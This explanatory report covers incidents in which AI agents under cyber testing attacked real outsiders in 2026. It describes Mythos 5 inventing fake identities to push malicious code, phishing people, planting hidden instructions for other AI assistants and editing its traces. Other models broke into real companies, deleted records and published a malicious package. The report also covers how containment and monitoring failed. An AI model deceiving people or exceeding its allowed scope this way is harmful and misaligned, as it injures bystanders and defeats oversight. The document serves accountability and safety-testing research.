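# Accountability of AI evaluators when safety testing causes an incident

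## What does AI safety testing involve, and how can it go wrong?

AI safety testing examines an AI model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, usually before the company that developed it releases it to the public. Testers check, for example, whether a model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon, whether it can break into a computer network on its own, and whether it deceives the people who operate it. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but government institutes and private organisations also do some, partly to verify developers' claims about their products. Several tests went wrong in 2026 when models that were supposed to attack imaginary targets acted against real people and organisations, which the testers had not anticipated.

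The basic unit of AI safety testing is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of Britain's state testing body, set out four early priorities for evaluations, which were abilities that would help someone do harm, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk of humans losing control of it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the same body wrote after its first year of testing, some evaluations are simple written exams that a second model marks against an expert's rubric. In others, specialists probe the model by hand, or researchers compare how well people do a task with and without its help. The evaluations behind the incidents of 2026 were of a different type, in which the model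 works as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps without a human directing each one.

### A hacking test, step by step

A common agent evaluation is based on capture the flag, a game that security professionals play. The tester builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network for measuring a model's hacking ability, and hides a piece of secret information (the "flag") on one of its machines. The tester then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools, returns the results and helps it recover from errors. All of this runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model away from other systems.

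Testers then give the agent a prompt. In one scenario used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the agent plays an employee of an invented company and has to attack the company's internal systems. The prompt states the goal but leaves the method to the agent. The agent might look for machines on the network, try weak passwords, read whatever files it can open and use what it finds to reach the next machine, until it has the flag or the run ends. Scoring is simple because the agent either produces the flag or does not. An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the exercise. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which staff made 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. Testers interpret the scores by comparing them with those of human experts, novices or earlier models.

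### Why testers remove protections

A developer that sells access to a model usually adds safeguards, such as a cyber classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests or outputs. Testers often switch this filter off because, with it running, a failed attempt could mean either that the model cannot hack or that the filter stopped it. Filters also have gaps that a determined attacker may find, so a government that wants to know the worst case needs to test the model without them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers who have only the public version of a model cannot evaluate it reliably, because its safeguards can hide how capable it is.

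The Claude models in Anthropic's tests kept their safety training, which discourages harmful behaviour, when the classifier was switched off. (Developers also make "helpful-only" versions without this training.) But the classifier would stop an agent's own attack on a bystander as well as a criminal's request, so switching it off removes both protections. Anthropic concluded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did to three outside organisations. Without these safeguards, only the agent's own judgement and the isolation of the test environment protect outsiders.

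Internet access weakens that isolation, but testers sometimes have a good reason to allow it. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a test without a connection may underestimate what an agent could do for a criminal. The AI Security Institute allowed access for this reason. But a connection that lets an agent download tools also lets it reach strangers' servers, websites and inboxes. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In July 2026 agents in its test used the connection to target real people and organisations, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

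The sandbox in that test separated the agents from the institute's other computers, and no agent tried to break out of it. This kind of sandbox protects the tester, but it does little to protect people outside the institute when the tester has deliberately given the agents access to the internet.

A route can also be open by mistake. In Anthropic's three incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Realism made this error more dangerous, because cyber ranges imitate real companies so that results apply to real conditions, and a realistic-looking target gives an agent no clear sign that it has left the exercise. Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A test with the classifier off and the internet open therefore needs some other barrier,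 such as limits on which addresses the agent can reach or live monitoring that can stop a run. The British test had no monitoring built for that purpose.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing, and they know their models best. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. By July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to search for cases of unintended internet access. But developers also have a commercial stake in the results, and the UK government observed in 2023 that outsiders had no way to verify companies' internal tests.

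An evaluator here is a body that tests models it did not build. Some evaluators are government institutes, and others, called third-party evaluators, are private companies or non-profits. All need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often submit to outside assessment that no law requires, and that evaluators typically get limited access, little technical information and days rather than weeks to do the work. Britain's government institute and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, had less than a week with one Claude model in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

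Four evaluators matter most for the events of 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's publicly funded evaluator. As of August, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Developers give it access as a trusted partner and even let it disable their filters.

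Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and NIST's page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report uses the older abbreviation. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supplied it with models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. It receives $10 million a year in public money. That is about one-eighth of the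 British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), while a commentary, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, put the British funding at almost six times the American. The Associated Press also found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Donors, including AISI, pay for most of its work. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Each company decides what METR may see, which can include its most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

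Irregular is a private company that supplies test environments to developers, and all three of Anthropic's incidents involved its environment. Anthropic calls such firms both "partners" and "vendors". "Vendors" implies that the developer is the customer, although Anthropic's account of the incidents gives no price or contract terms. Irregular's role in testing a Claude model depends on Anthropic choosing to work with it.

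### Three ways a test can fail

A testing incident occurs when an evaluation harms, targets or exposes people or systems outside the test. A failed attack still counts, because even an attempt blocked by an outsider shows that the tester had lost control of the exercise. The people affected have usually never heard of the test or agreed to it.

A second kind of failure is a security breach at the evaluator by an outsider. Evaluators are attractive targets because some of them hold credentials for unreleased models or models without safeguards. METR (2026) describes two episodes from that year. In March, an attacker found an app that a METR researcher had put online, where a flaw had silently disabled the login check. The attacker asked the app's AI agent for its access key and used the key over three weeks to consume model credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because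 its evaluations routinely use huge volumes of credits and partly because the developer had donated them, so no bill arrived. In May, while attackers were probing METR's systems, a bug in a public website left unpublished evaluation data open to anyone who discovered it. Some of the data came from sensitive models and was in the database by accident. METR found no sign that anyone had taken sensitive information in either episode, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. The loss would have been much more serious if the key had given access to a model without safeguards.

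The remaining failure is a wrong or biased result. A test gives a false negative when it misses a dangerous ability and a false positive when it overstates one. Too little time or access can cause either error, and so can poor elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. A clumsy prompt can make a model look harmless, while tuning the set-up on the same tasks later used in the test can make it look more capable than it is. Financial and career interests, or the wish to keep a developer's goodwill, may also bias what an evaluator finds or publishes. A wrong result causes no immediate harm, but it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

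One mistake can cause more than one of these failures. In some of the British runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. That would have distorted the score, and the AI Security Institute thinks that near-impossible tasks also make agents more likely to break the rules. This report focuses on harm to outsiders and discusses breaches and bad results where they affect whether a tester deserves trust.

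### Evaluations, audits and investigations

An evaluation examines a model, while an audit examines whether an organisation, its records or its controls meet a standard set in advance. People often use the two terms interchangeably. METR, for instance, holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant assesses whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. Model evaluations offer no comparable assurance. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young to certify a system as safe, and its founding document had already disclaimed that aim.

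An incident investigation reconstructs an event from logs and other evidence to establish what happened, why, and whom it affected. METR lists investigations separately from evaluations among its services, and the two require only partly overlapping skills. A team that is expert at measuring whether a model can hack may still set its own network rules badly. After July 2026, AISI announced that it was "auditing" its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Strictly speaking, this was a retrospective review of its own records rather than an audit, because the institute was examining itself.

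No outside body whose job was to check the evaluator discovered any of the faults of 2026. AISI's own security staff spotted the suspicious traffic, and AISI investigated. Irregular and Anthropic both missed the misconfiguration in Irregular's environment until Anthropic searched its old transcripts, which it did only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. An independent security researcher found the bug on METR's website and chose to report it. AISI and Anthropic both asked METR for an independent review afterwards, but they did so by choice, and AISI was still working out the scope with METR when it published its account. Evaluators look for faults that developers have missed or would prefer not to find, but an evaluator may have nobody to do the same for it.

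## What happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026?

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking ability acted against people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI published a blog post and a technical report (INC-2026-07-28-01) on 4 August. In October it published a study of why the model had behaved this way, and Anthropic, the model's developer, published its own.

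### What AISI was testing

In a routine test, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. The test consisted of 122 runs, each a capture-the-flag exercise. AISI did not design the exercises to show how an agent would treat strangers.

Staff switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents access to the open internet, as was standard in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. According to the institute, all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, which restrict what an agent can reach. It had not yet built these controls into its cyber ranges, where agents were told to attack targets.

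AISI acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents in its prompts what they must not do on the internet, the legal news service Out-Law reported. AISI said it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended and respect its limits.

### The attempt on an open-source project

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, behaved worst. In one run, it looked for a route to its goal outside the simulated network and searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It chose an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Corrupting software that a target may use, rather than attacking the target directly, is called a supply-chain attack.

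The agent researched the project's maintainers and submitted a change containing malicious code. The change needed a maintainer's approval to take effect, so the agent created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to real people, including some messages that The Record described as phishing emails. Elsewhere, it left hidden instructions that it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read and follow.

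One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

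### How often each model did it

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, and AISI traced the tenth to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
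| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its task about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough because most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and the runs were not independent, since later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub. The lack of such actions by the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if they had misbehaved at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the chance of seeing nothing in 44 runs would have been more than one in four.

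### Discovery after three days

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation started checking within minutes and found the malicious change on GitHub, and AISI declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

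AISI responded quickly, within one hour of learning about the unsanctioned activity. But the activity had begun on Saturday 25 July, at least two days and possibly more than three before anyone at AISI noticed that its agents were targeting strangers.

AISI learned of the incident through an alert from general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. The agent had set off the alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

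### What prevented harm

People outside AISI stopped the worst outcomes. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI's sandbox held, but it protected only AISI's own systems. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, because there was no technical barrier.

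AISI's description of the consequences has become firmer over time. In August it said that its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, and that some actions had had a limited effect in contained circumstances. In the blog post that accompanied its October study, AISI (2026) said that the incident had caused no real-world harm. That is true only if "harm" excludes the trouble the test caused other people. A maintainer had to deal with malicious code and a group of invented supporters. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and it had to help AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with.

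### AISI's account of the causes

In AISI's view, the agent did all this to complete its assigned task, and several faults in the test made it more likely to do so.

One fault was the prompt error that made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. That error can't fully explain what happened, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the task.

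The agent's memory also contributed to the incident. In a long task, the record of an agent's actions outgrows the amount of text the model can handle, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary in the July run described real people as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated, so any agent continuing from it began with those errors.

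Without instructions or live monitoring, AISI had two fewer chances to stop the agent. Both gaps stemmed from a judgement about internet access that AISI had made for weaker models and left in place too long. AISI had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a post reporting that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but models were already ignoring the intended route in this kind of exercise, which was a good reason to reconsider what else an agent with internet access might try.

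### Replaying the attack

AISI's August report left open whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. To investigate, AISI researchers reran many times the point at which the agent was about to submit the malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, summarised the record of the July run up to that point and replaced the misleading words about personas and simulation with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the internet was real.

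Ten models then continued the task from this summary. Each model ran 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225 runs. The replays could not affect anyone because a simulator with no internet access responded to the agent's commands. Separately, the researchers asked the models direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour, at least in the replays, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when asked.

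The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues rightly call concerning. The other 22 runs matter just as much for judging the test, because they suggest that a plain prohibition, which AISI had left out in July, stops this model most of the time. The figure doesn't directly estimate what a rule would have achieved in July, because testers usually put rules in the prompt, where a model might take more notice of them, and because these runs also included the 16 clarifications.

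Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models that the researchers compared closely often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all of them Anthropic's. Across all ten models, 42% of the replays ended with the agent continuing the attack or preparing to.

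### Did the model believe its own excuses?

Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained some explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no, and they catalogued 15 types of invalid argument in its answers. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 cited as a sign that the testers had planted it, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulated world, although the year was 2026. In others it argued that a responsible designer would never direct an agent at a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

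Every invalid argument that the researchers found was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the agent to carry on. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using "motivated reasoning", and they suspect that its training rewarded conclusions that help complete a task, whether or not the evidence supports them.

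The pattern is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. AISI lacked the details of Anthropic's training process needed to test it. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour. They also used Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was itself under study, to run the simulations and classify the results.

### Is the problem limited to Mythos 5?

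Replaying one incident many times tested only one situation, so the same researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
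|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
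| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried at least once. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning was mostly about practical difficulties, so it might attack if attacking were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 could be too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

The newer Anthropic models mostly behaved well, but AISI's researchers were unwilling to conclude that the problem was largely solved, because those models were also much better at recognising a test of their alignment. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well elsewhere. Mythos 5 said it suspected a test in only 2% of its runs, so its bad results are easier to trust than its successors' good ones. Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results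 of its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models are aware of being tested. AISI's data cannot settle this. That would require tests that the models do not recognise as tests, and the July incident shows that the most realistic tests can be dangerous.

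### Was the model or the test at fault?

Commentators divided the blame in different ways. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the tester as the attacker. The trade press tended to focus on the model, as in Arghire's (2026) headline, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. According to Out-Law, a few sceptics wondered whether the year's incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools.

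Anthropic's first statement drew attention to the testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". In October the company was much harder on its own model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", while also pointing out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. AISI had accepted in August that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

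There is good evidence against the model. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same evaluation, sometimes when the task was solvable, and in the replays it attacked a person it could correctly identify as real. AISI tested it without a cyber classifier and stressed that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. A tendency to attack bystanders could therefore matter outside a test too.

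The case against the test rests on three safeguards that AISI controlled. If AISI had restricted the addresses available to Mythos 5, the model could not have reached the maintainer, whatever it was inclined to do. A rule in the prompt would probably have helped, and live monitoring could have ended the run days earlier.

Both failures were necessary for the incident, but the model's failure excuses AISI less than AISI's failure excuses the model. A government tests models because it does not yet know whether they will behave, so the safety of a test should not depend on their behaving. AISI appears to accept this, writing in October that a test environment has to keep a model from doing harm even when the model acts in ways nobody expected. Mythos 5 argued that responsible designers would not leave a stranger within reach. This was not valid evidence about the maintainer, though it correctly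 described how a test ought to work.

AISI's October paper covers only the model's share of the blame. AISI's researchers worked closely with Anthropic on it. The two organisations discussed their findings with each other, and a small number of researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. Both organisations also had the most at stake in the paper's conclusions. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, which has agreed to carry out an independent review.

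### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before it would resume them. It would tighten controls on internet access, which staff would have to justify each time instead of granting by default. It would monitor evaluations in real time so that it could flag or block actions outside the task. It would also reconsider how it designs evaluations and their environments, including by adding checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

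AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that all three changes are in place. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, supported the work, which also covered how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. AISI said it could now resume "most evaluation activity" and described the changes as a first phase.

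These measures address the faults AISI identified in its own test. Network controls matter most, because they work even if a model ignores its instructions and a monitor fails to detect it. The evidence that the measures are in place and effective comes from AISI itself.

AISI has reported less progress on its review of past evaluations. When it disclosed the incident, it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, iTnews reported. By 25 November, almost four months after the incident, it had not posted any results of the review on its blog. A first scan can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search of its own transcripts in July overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which turned out to contain a fourth incident.

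## Who answers for a test that a private evaluator runs for a developer?

AISI designed its July test, ran it and kept the logs, so responsibility for the set-up was clear. Private testing often splits those jobs between two companies. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Irregular had built the test environments, and Anthropic had supplied the models and prompts. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and neither company noticed for months. Anthropic has since accepted responsibility for the fixes, but neither company has said in its account of the incidents which of them was supposed to check that the machines were offline.

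### What the models did to outsiders

The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A fourth, found in August, brought the total to seven runs. Each of the seven was a capture-the-flag exercise whose prompt wrongly told Claude that it was offline.

The most serious incident happened in an exercise Irregular had designed about a malicious employee who tries to reach a company's production database, the live one it runs on. The name Irregular invented for the company matched the domain of a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real but carried on. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded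 user data in bulk and deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 harmed a company it had no prior information about. It found instructions telling new programmers to install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package under that name. To register with PyPI, it needed an email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the email sign-up, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Hakan (2026), in *The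 recent Anthropic security incident*, reports that a member of an online group looking for traces of AI agents had identified the package, mlflow-ui, on his own.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped once it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. When Anthropic later reran parts of this episode, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic suspects that it stopped the first time by luck. The incident found in August happened in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident as closely.

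### One environment, several developers

Irregular's other customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. On 5 August, Meta said that its model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service after a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems. In an interview carried by the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2026), a reporter said that Meta would not give more detail about what its model had done.

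Some of these attacks were on the same victim. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that the incident with the matching name involved "a few" of its customers and that different models had targeted the domain. A developer would normally see only its own model's transcripts, but Irregular ran the environment for all of them, so only Irregular was in a position to notice that competing developers' models were attacking one real website. It did not notice until 27 July, when Anthropic shared the results of its own search. Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

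### A misconfiguration or a misunderstanding?

In July, Anthropic described the cause as both a "misconfiguration" that had left the machines online and a "misunderstanding" with its partner about whether they were online. Unlike a misconfiguration, which can be one company's technical mistake, a misunderstanding involves both companies. The difference mattered enough that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction stating that a misunderstanding had left the environment connected. Meta, by contrast, attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular alone.

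OpenAI's account is some evidence for Meta's version, because the instructions to OpenAI's models also wrongly stated that they had no internet access. If two developers held the same false belief about Irregular's environment, the fault was probably in how Irregular configured or described it rather than in a single conversation with Anthropic. That doesn't excuse the developers, since either could have tested the connection before relying on it.

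Irregular accepts that it unintentionally made internet access available and that "human oversight" led to the choice of the fictional company's name. It normally checks that a fictional company has no real counterpart, but it missed this one because the domain was not widely known. It says that a developer typically wants results within 48 to 72 hours and that an assessment involves at least thousands of simulated attacks. Fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident, usually after hundreds of steps.

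Each assessment involves thousands of runs, so a rate only slightly below one in 10,000 would still produce an attack on a stranger every few assessments.

Irregular also wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents disclosed in July involved a different fictional scenario. A coincidence of names can't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. All the incidents may share a fault in the network, but Irregular examined only one of them in detail in its post.

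Security experts criticised the post harshly. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He noted that Irregular had given no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrective measures and provided no criteria outsiders could use to check them. He also objected to its assurance that it had no evidence of a breach at any customer, because the customers were the AI developers and the victims were other organisations. These criticisms are fair, but The Record was wrong to report that Irregular had not said whether the victims had been notified. Irregular said they had been, but did not state who had told them or when.

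### Who was responsible for each step

A test like this involves at least six duties. The table compares how the companies handled them in the Claude incidents with the rules Anthropic later set for outside evaluators in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Duty | In the incidents | Anthropic's rule since August |
|---|---|---|
| Design the scenario and network | Irregular | Evaluator confirms that the task is solvable |
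| Set limits in the prompt | Anthropic's prompt set none on where to look | Every prompt states targets, permitted actions and boundaries |
| Check that the network is closed | No clear owner | A check before every evaluation |
| Watch the run | No clear owner | Evaluator monitors continuously and ends a run that leaves its scope |
| Read the logs afterwards | Anthropic read a sample; Irregular has not described its routine | None stated |
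| Warn victims | Anthropic, once it had found them | None stated |

The first two duties had owners, but they depended on each other. Anthropic's prompt made a claim about a network that Irregular controlled, and apparently nobody checked the claim against the network. The false claim gave Claude a reason to treat every real system it reached as part of the simulation, so the prompt made an open connection more dangerous than if it had not mentioned the internet at all.

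No one was clearly responsible for checking the network. Anthropic wrote that validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped, and that both companies could have taken measures to prevent the incidents. When companies share responsibility in this way, each can assume that the other has done the work. Irregular hinted at the same problem when it promised a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with customers.

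No one was clearly responsible for live monitoring either, although each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to act. Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that its security drive in the spring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Irregular argued that monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, replied in The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

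Irregular's argument is somewhat persuasive for tests that need the internet, where a monitor has to distinguish a permitted download from an attack. It is much less so for tests that are supposed to be offline, where any contact with a public address is a warning sign, whatever the agent is doing. When Anthropic widened its search after the fourth incident, it began by looking for such contact.

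The developer, not the evaluator, found the incidents by reading the logs. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified the three incidents. Its files had contained evidence of them since April, and evidence of the case it missed since January.

Whoever found the victims was left to warn them. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on the same day as Irregular, but could reach only two at first. Without its search, the organisations might never have learned of the intrusions. By September it had notified everyone affected. This improvised approach is risky because when several developers' models attacked the same website, each company could easily have assumed that another had already warned its owner.

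### Why the developer should answer first

Anthropic has said that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) similarly says that the safety of Anthropic's models remains the company's responsibility even when outsiders evaluate them. At least one legislator also treated Meta as responsible. Meta had blamed Irregular, but a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it decides to authorise tests with reduced safeguards.

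This is the right starting point, because the developer decides whether to hand over a model without its cyber classifier and can refuse until someone has shown that the environment is closed. The developer also controls how the model behaves. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, but it revised that view in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Irregular had no part in training this bias into the model, and neither company has said that Irregular was warned about it.

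But a developer's responsibility should not excuse the evaluator. Irregular sells expertise in running dangerous tests safely, and only Irregular could see what was happening across its customers. Whether either company is legally liable to the victims is a separate question.

### What Anthropic now asks of outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It says it follows the same practices internally.

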